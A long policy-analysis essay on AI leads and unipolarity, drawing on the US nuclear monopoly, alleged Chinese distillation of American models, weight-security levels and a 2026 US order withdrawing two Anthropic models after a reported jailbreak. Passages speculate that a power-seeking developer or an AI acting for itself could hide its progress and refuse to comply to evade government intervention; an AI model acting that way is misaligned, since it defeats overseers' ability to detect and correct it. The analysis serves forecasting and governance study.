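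These views can be reconciled, because the Soviet Union could get its bomb design from spies and still need years to make the plutonium. In August 1945 it didn't know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists searching Germany then found 100 tons of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which made the find about as useful as a spy's information. The first plutonium production reactor later had to shut down for a year. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

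Without any theft, the American lead might have lasted 55 to 73 months, putting the first Soviet test between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. The official American stockpile was 299 weapons in 1950 and 438 in 1951, well below the 1,000 that the Sarov researchers considered insufficient. Better security would therefore have prolonged the monopoly without making it decisive.

The United States also tried to keep uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's supply. The policy failed because uranium turned out to be common once governments looked for it, and the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany in 1946. Today's export controls on AI chips are similar, but advanced chips have to be manufactured, so a country can't get around the controls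 by finding a natural supply.

The most useful information the Soviet Union received may have been that the bomb worked, which the United States made public by using it. In May 1945 Kurchatov was asking for only about 400 more people for the Soviet project. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority.

### Why Washington didn't use its monopoly

Some prominent people wanted the United States to act before the Soviet Union caught up. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester examines why America neither attacked nor threatened to attack in order to stay the only nuclear power. According to *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, Quester counts Winston Churchill, Groves, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard and several generals among the advocates of preventive war. A commenter on the LessWrong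 post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes von Neumann as saying of preventive war, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?"

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had the most developed argument. He wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the United States had the bomb, and he would have been prepared to carry out the threat. He thought a one-sided nuclear war would be less terrible than a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he wanted a world government that would make such a war impossible.

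Quester gives a moral and political explanation for why none of this happened. He argues that a liberal democracy couldn't start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubts that a preventive war would have solved the problem for good, since defeating the Soviet Union wouldn't have stopped nuclear weapons from reappearing later. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) instead argues that no American president who actually faced the prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

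The two explanations have different implications for AI. A more ruthless government with the same lead might have become the single pole if scruples held the United States back, but it would have failed if the weapons were inadequate. The stockpile figures support the second explanation at least until 1948, but the two are hard to separate, because a government that intended to use its monopoly would have built more bombs. The United States built seven in 1946 and only four in 1947. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the United States probably did have a decisive advantage, in that it could have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but didn't use it. Preventing a Soviet bomb would have required less than conquest, but it would still have meant finding and destroying secret plants across a very large country, and doing so again whenever new ones appeared.

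Milder pressure didn't work either. Secretary of State James Byrnes saw the bomb as a decisive advantage in his meetings with Soviet leaders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Stalin expected this and decided to deny the Americans any diplomatic benefit by showing that he wouldn't be intimidated. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and he reprimanded his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for being too soft on the West. Holloway explains that Stalin saw little risk in this because the United States was demobilising and tired of war, and he didn't expect another major war for twenty or thirty years.

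### The Baruch Plan

The remaining route to a single nuclear power was an agreement. On June 14, 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch addressed the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could do other atomic work under licence.

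This division was supposed to make inspection manageable. Because only the Authority could run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands would be a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out what each reactor was for, as they would if national governments could run their own. The Authority would also survey the world's uranium and thorium, and its inspectors would have free access to look for secret work.

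The Authority's plants would be spread around the world, and Baruch acknowledged that a country that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Punishment therefore had to be fast and certain. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto it, so Baruch insisted that there be no veto to protect countries that broke the agreement.

Bostrom treats the plan as an attempt at the benign route to a singleton. It probably wouldn't have created a single pole under the definition adopted earlier, because member states would have kept their armies, and a great power might have been able to seize a plant and hold it long enough to build a bomb. The plan would have come much closer if the Authority had also had forces that could defeat any member.

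The Soviet Union responded five days later with its own proposal. The main disagreement was about who had to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working, so other countries would have to accept inspection while America was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first, which would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check whether others were building bombs. Molotov condemned the American plan as a way to preserve the monopoly. His government later accepted permanent international inspection, but wanted to place it within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

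The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved its report, including Baruch's proposals, on December 31, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could block it, and it had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

Bostrom attributes the rejection to voting power, since Stalin could see that the Soviet Union and its allies would be easily outvoted. Holloway's account in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggests that better voting rules wouldn't have been enough. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Americans weren't very committed either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International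 Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946, about when Baruch made his speech. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one of its causes would have been enough on its own.

A slow takeoff gives governments more time to negotiate, but more time might not have helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on how to control nuclear weapons. They went ten months after Hiroshima without discussing the substance of the problem, then argued for six months with neither side giving way. The American monopoly lasted more than two and a half years after those talks failed, and both governments spent that time building bombs.

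### Testing the comparison with AI

The monopoly didn't lead to unipolarity, but that doesn't show that such leads rarely do. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole period is in some respects a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made their decisions instead of relying on the result. The same caution applies to the mechanisms described above, since some of them would work differently with AI.

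#### Speed and production

The American lead was long in calendar time but short compared with the time needed to build a decisive arsenal. If American weapons research and production had run three times as fast while the Soviet programme kept its actual pace, the United States would have had its 1957 arsenal in 1949, just as the monopoly ended. At ten times the pace, it would have had that arsenal by late 1946. Greater speed could therefore have changed the outcome, but, as Kokotajlo's corrected argument implies, only if the Soviet programme had not sped up too.

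Shulman (2011) argues that if an intelligence explosion speeds up progress enough, gaps like those between the first nuclear powers would let the leader secure its monopoly, and doing so would take far fewer resources and lives than it would have taken the United States. Unlike an atomic bomb, which can't help to design or manufacture the next one, an AI might improve its successors. But after 1945 the United States was limited mostly by production. It already had a working design, yet two years later it had only 13 weapons. The nuclear case is therefore a better guide to an AI leader that needs large numbers of weapons than to one that can win with software.

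#### Copying and catching up

Theft could reduce an AI lead much more than it reduced the nuclear one. The Soviet Union needed years of mining and construction to use the bomb design that Fuchs gave it, whereas a thief with stolen model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

On the other hand, a nuclear follower has less catching up to do than an AI follower. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate after being attacked, while AI has no obvious plateau. Holloway puts the Soviet stockpile at about a tenth of the American one in the mid-1950s, yet it made an American attack far more dangerous. A country with a tenth of the leader's AI capability might get no comparable protection.

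#### Who holds the lead

The American government owned the bomb and commanded the armed forces. But private companies develop most advanced AI, so a state would have to gain control of a company's lead before it could use that lead for conquest or offer to give it up in a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear programmes are easier to verify from outside than AI development, so a modern equivalent of the Baruch Plan would be harder to enforce.

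Bostrom uses the episode mainly to ask whether the holder of a decisive advantage would use it. He lists reasons why human organisations hold back. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding tenfold, officials don't know how an unprecedented plan will turn out, and people feel bound by rules and roles. An AI acting for itself might have none of these inhibitions. A government using AI would still have most of them, but it might be able to avoid the enormous harm of nuclear war. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm everyone else at the press of a button without killing anyone. Quester's argument about liberal democracies' unwillingness to commit mass slaughter would then offer much less reassurance.

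## Chinese distillation of American models and the security of model weights

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of building their AI largely from the outputs of American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

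American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Their software automatically switched routes when an American company blocked one.

### What distillation transfers

To distil a model, a company sends it many prompts, keeps the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the student model can learn the steps to a solution as well as the solution itself.

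Distillation takes fairly little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. R1 scores 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of advanced science. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scores 94.3% and 62.1% on the same tests, and one with 1.5 billion scores 83.9% and 33.8%.

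Distilled models may also do worse outside the areas their developers optimised for, particularly when a task requires recalling a lot of facts. Distillation can't easily replace large-scale reinforcement learning, which relies on the model's own trial and error. A company that wants its model to reason well about many kinds of problems probably still has to do much of that training itself.

Stealing the weights gives a rival the exact model without any training, even if the developer has never released it. A company that distils needs a strong model of its own to start from, enough computing power to train it, and continued access to the American model. The result only approximates a model already on sale, and neither method gives the rival any chips.

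### How much distillation explains

China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In the fuller statement in China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), she also credited open cooperation. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry didn't answer any of the allegations about particular companies. As far as is publicly known, the companies hadn't answered them either. Later that month China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

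The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", but some of its details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek might have used them for DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out that December, but the original R1 came out in early 2025 and could only have learned from older models on the list, such as GPT-4o.

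The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. The AI writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Fable 5's arrival at June 9, 177 days before December 3. Moonshot had released K3 by July 18, when Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported on it. Less than six weeks is very little time to train a large model, so the Fable 5 data probably went into the last stage of K3's training.

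That would fit the view in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own, and that distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch from a strong model to a nearly leading one.

Epoch AI's estimate also lies between the American and Chinese positions. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Based on what it calls patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. If distillation cuts the requirement to a third, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power still has only about a third of what it needs.

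Copying ideas also helps followers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy followers too. And a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, during which the leader would make further progress.

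On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us". This is too strong, since a company can distil a model and then improve the result by other means. Moonshot gave K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

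### Measured leads in late 2026

Most published measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through a developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the gap between the two is also a rough guide to the American lead over China.

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI progress. On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the American lead is held by a few companies that keep their weights private.

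The 93-day figure depends on the date of the comparison. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on October 23, when customers could first use it through Moonshot's own service, and 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability in mid-October, and it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks on whole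 networks. AISI cautions that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April.

Cyber tests also measure only the abilities that a developer chooses to release. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code before publishing the model's weights. A test of the public model could therefore make China seem further behind than it is.

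In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios contrasts this estimate with Kimi K3, which arrived ten weeks later and rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks. Both the estimate and the benchmark results could be right, because a model can be close to the frontier in general and well behind it in hacking.

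The choice of test matters even for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the secret ones are probably the better guide. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

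The gaps among closed developers are smaller and change often. Three companies tied at 53 in the October scores, although Anthropic had another model five points higher. On Epoch AI's capability index in May, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1, with overlapping margins of error. By Raschka's method, Anthropic's model was about eight weeks behind Google's, because Google had reached a slightly higher score in February and Anthropic released its model in April. But their scores were far too close to be sure which model was better.

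All of these figures compare public models. If an American company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a three-month gap between their public models means a six-month gap between their best models. If both wait equally long, the public gap is accurate. The distinction between public and internal models will matter more as AI does more of the research, because a leader gains from a model as soon as its own staff can use it. Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from distilling it.

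### How secure the weights are

A leader that withholds its best model still has to stop others from stealing it. The standard vocabulary for this comes from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort and look for easy targets.
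- SL3: criminal syndicates and the developer's own employees.
- SL4: routine operations by the world's leading state hackers.
- SL5: operations that those same states treat as a top priority.

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker points out that developers don't publicly state which security level they have reached. The speaker adds that some model weights are still on researchers' own computers, outside the data centres. Proposals from security specialists suggest that SL5 remains a goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first released in 2026, describes the attackers SL5 is meant to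 stop as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that improve AI, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Even a developer at SL5 could therefore have the ideas behind its next model stolen.

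### What a single theft does to a lead

Stealing the leader's model weights nearly closes the gap between the two best models, but the leader then keeps improving the original and may still become dominant. If security were the main determinant of polarity, a theft should usually be enough to prevent that.

Suppose one step is the progress the leader makes in a month at today's pace. Suppose also that the thief needs a month to get the stolen model working and then advances at half the leader's pace because it has fewer chips.

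| | Today's pace | Ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's progress per month | 1 step | 10 steps |
| Thief's progress per month, after the first | 0.5 steps | 5 steps |
| Gap one month after the theft | 1 step | 10 steps |
| Gap three months after the theft | 2 steps | 20 steps |
| Time the thief needs to close that gap if the leader stops | 4 months | 4 months |

A six-month lead today equals six steps. After a theft, the leader needs 11 months to regain a six-step lead at today's pace, but only 18 days at ten times that pace. A leader in a fast takeoff could therefore be far ahead in ability again within weeks.

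But its lead in calendar time grows no faster, because the thief speeds up too. Three months after the theft, the lead is four months in both columns. If power conversion means winning a contest between AIs over a computer network, a 20-step lead might be decisive when a two-step lead would not be. If it means building weapons for a year, a four-month lead is too short in both cases.

How much a theft narrows the leader's advantage depends largely on the thief's computing power. A thief that could match the leader's pace after the first month would stay only one month behind, while one that could run the stolen model but not improve it would keep falling further behind. Restricting a rival's access to chips therefore limits the damage from poor security.

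Repeated thefts would do much more damage than a single theft. A thief that steals a new copy every three months, and takes a month to put each one to work, never uses a model more than four months old. Distillation has a similar but weaker effect, since each American release gives Chinese developers a new model to learn from. Both limit how many months ahead the leader can be, but a faster takeoff means that the same number of months produces a larger gap in ability.

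### How security and speed combine

A fast takeoff also shortens the time the leader has to keep its weights secret. Suppose that the chance of theft is the same every month, and that the leader becomes dominant unless someone steals its weights before it finishes both its takeoff and its power conversion. The leader's chance of becoming dominant is then:

| Monthly chance of theft | Finished in 7 months | Finished in 24 months |
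|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 8% |
| 1% | 93% | 79% |

A leader that starts with poor security and a slow path has an 8% chance. Speeding up alone raises this to 48%, and better security alone raises it to 79%. If all four cases are equally likely, security accounts for about 79% of the variance between them and speed for about 17%, with the rest due to their interaction.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison favours security by assuming that a single theft always prevents dominance and that the leader is otherwise far enough ahead. At the end of 2026, the second assumption looks doubtful. With a lead of about three months, even perfect security would bring dominance only if takeoff and power conversion together took less than three months, or if rivals couldn't resist until well into their own takeoffs. Otherwise the leader would run out of time even without a theft, as the United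 States probably would have done without any spies in the Manhattan Project.

Security can therefore decide the outcome when a leader would have won without a theft, but security alone can't give anyone a long enough lead. The evidence on distillation also shows that a leader's advantage can shrink even when its weights are secure, because leaks through its products lower persistence in RAND's formula, as theft does.

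### Whether automated research removes the spies

Kokotajlo argued in his exchange with Davidson that spies would have few humans left to recruit once AIs did the research. He also thought that stopping AIs from leaking would be easier than stopping a whole industry of people, and that the leader's AIs would be better at defending its computers than a rival's older AIs would be at attacking them.

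If he is right, speed and security aren't independent, because the monthly chance of a theft would fall as the takeoff progressed. Some of the variance that the table attributes to security would then be due to takeoff.

His argument is stronger for ideas than for weights. Automation could end the conversations and glimpses of screens that RAND worries about, but a hacker could still copy the weights without understanding how the model works. People would also still run the data centres and maintain the machines. The protection would also come late, because humans who still supervise the research know enough to be worth recruiting, and a theft in that period might give a rival the system it needs to automate its own research. Nevo also expects AI to make less capable attackers more dangerous, which could raise the risk before the leader's defences improve.

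Distillation supports Davidson's reply that most technology spreads without spying, because rivals can distil any model the leader sells. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to make distillation harder by looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing what they find and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. But rivals can also buy other customers' conversations with a model, a route that Martindale describes as difficult to close. The surest defence is to keep the best models off the market, but the leader would then lose income, as Christiano pointed out.

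## The US order to withdraw two Anthropic models in June 2026, and when governments step in

A leading AI developer that protects its models from foreign spies can still lose control of them to its own government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The episode is rare evidence of what prompts a government to act against a leading developer and how fast it can do so.

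### From a voluntary framework to an order

Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic at first gave it to only 12 American technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their systems before hackers had anything similar. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order on government review of such models in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies racing China.

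Trump signed a new version on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The abandoned draft had allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

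On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public. Amazon researchers soon found a way around those safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

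Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. Washington time they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

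Two weeks later Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

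OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. On June 26, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. He reasons that the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. No company can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Lutnick's wording supports Conner's argument. When he announced Fable 5's return, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it,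 according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The administration finalised its framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

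### What set the order off

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was Amazon's report, and Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious its findings were. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the researchers had only asked what defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access.

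Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Officials also suspected that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos had ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Amazon's call may therefore have determined when the government restricted Anthropic more than whether it did.

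Officials were worried about what other people might do with Anthropic's product, and none of these accounts suggests they feared Anthropic itself would become too powerful. They also learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, which could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. If Anthropic had used the model only in its own research, Amazon would have had nothing to test and probably nobody would have called the White House. This seriously limits the episode's use in forecasting polarity, because a developer that is pulling ahead has good reasons to keep its best models private.

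### Whether the order reached internal use

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a German engineer in San Francisco needed a licence just as a customer in Berlin did. This immediately affected the company's many employees from abroad. Two weeks later, Lutnick's second letter let them use Mythos 5 again.

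American employees needed no licence, and Anthropic didn't have to stop training models. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic's researchers used Fable and Mythos to automate much of their own work, while safeguards prevented outsiders from doing the same with Fable. The order therefore shut down the product everywhere, but the feedback loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion continued with fewer people.

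The executive order has the same weakness. Its 30 days of government access come before a planned release, so they don't apply to a model that a company never releases. Developers may ask whether a model still under development is covered, but they don't have to, and the test for coverage is the model's hacking ability, not how much it speeds up AI research.

The government could go further under the legal theory it used in June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a broad reading of the order could require licences wherever foreign employees develop or maintain AI infrastructure. Using this power could directly slow the leading company's research, but officials would first have to know what the company was doing. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI has called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents,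 greater visibility into internal deployments, and response powers established before the next emergency.

### How long a government needs

To stop a leader, a government must notice what is happening, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Call the total time G, counted from the start of the leader's takeoff. In the notation used earlier, the leader finishes its takeoff and its power conversion after T + C, so the government is in time only if

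G < T + C.

Takeoff length alone doesn't determine how long a government has to step in. If the takeoff lasts a week but the leader then needs a year to build weapons, the government still has most of a year to stop it. The deadline could also come earlier, because a leader might become able to defy its government before it can dominate anyone else.

The events of 2026 provide rough figures for each part of G.

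| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Introduction of Mythos to the first export controls on it | about two months |
| Public release of Fable 5 to the order | three days |
| Amazon's warning to the order | about a day |
| Order to shutdown | under five hours |
| Executive order to a finished framework | about two months |

The government decided on the order and enforced it quickly. How long the government took to notice is harder to measure, because it knew about Mythos from the start but took two months to conclude that it should restrict the model.

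Suppose a takeoff lasts three weeks and power conversion takes one more. A government that needs two months to understand the situation would be a month late, even if it could shut the company down within an hour of deciding to. A government that understood within a week could act on the eighth day. The executive order's 30-day review would be useless in either case because it would take longer than the takeoff and power conversion combined. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that if human-level AI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend, and annual assessments would be too slow. They propose tracking many indicators in real time instead.

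A six-month takeoff leaves enough time for everything in the table to happen again, including the two months of hesitation, but probably not enough for legislation. When Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June, Congress was still considering a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology, a power the department had already assumed in its letter to Anthropic.

In a takeoff lasting several years, lack of time is no longer the main obstacle to government action, because Congress can pass laws and agencies can hire inspectors. But companies can also sue, lobby and negotiate, and governments can reverse their decisions. The June controls lasted 18 days. A leader in a three-year takeoff could survive many such interruptions, so the government would have to act in time and then sustain its opposition.

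#### Why the next response might be slower or faster

The one-day response depended on legal shortcuts. Commerce can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly common for chip exports to China. Commerce had never sent one this broad. According to S&P Global (2026), senior Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to.

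The order's legal basis may not hold. Commerce had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. LawAI's Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Days before the order, a writer in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without plausible backing in a statute. But the government got what it wanted from Anthropic within hours and lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and courts are a weak check on such a short intervention. If they eventually reject the legal theory behind the order, the next government might have to wait for Congress to act, which could take a year instead of a day.

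Enforcement was quick because Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company sells its models through services it can switch off. A company that intended to seize power would be more likely to delay detection by hiding its progress or delay enforcement by refusing to comply, and an AI acting for itself might do both.

Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and no details of the national security concern. If Moussouris was right, the government withdrew a commercial product over a routine use of it. A government that has one day to decide will sometimes stop the wrong company, and it may then be more reluctant to act when the danger is real.

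A single episode involving one company with a long-running feud can't establish a typical value for G. But it shows that a government can act within a day when it has a legal tool and takes an alarm seriously. Takeoffs of months are therefore not fast enough by themselves to escape intervention, though a forecaster going by the usual pace of legislation might have assumed they were. For takeoffs of that length, whether officials can see what is happening inside the company probably matters more than speed. Speed could still be decisive for takeoffs of days or a few weeks, unless officials were already watching the company closely.

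### Holding a leader back, or helping it

Many objections to the June measures concern competition with China. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell theirs. On this view, licensing makes AI unipolarity led by the United States less likely.

Delaying American releases could shrink or widen the true US lead over China. If every American release came a month later and Chinese releases didn't, the gap between the two countries' released models would shrink from about three months to two. But American developers could still use the new models in their own research during the extra month, and Chinese companies would have to wait longer to distil them. Both effects would tend to widen the true lead, while lost revenue would tend to shrink it.

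Licensing can also change who leads within the country. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving the model of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested. If a president used this power repeatedly, it could leave one favoured developer where there had been several close rivals. The government also gains, because the framework lets it use a model before other trusted partners can. At today's pace, 30 days of early access is a small advantage, but if AI were improving ten times faster, the same 30 days would cover about ten months of progress at the current rate.

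#### A single national project

The government could go much further and take charge of AI development. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He didn't think this required outright nationalisation. The leading laboratories and cloud companies might join voluntarily, and their relationship with the government could resemble the one between defence contractors and the Pentagon.

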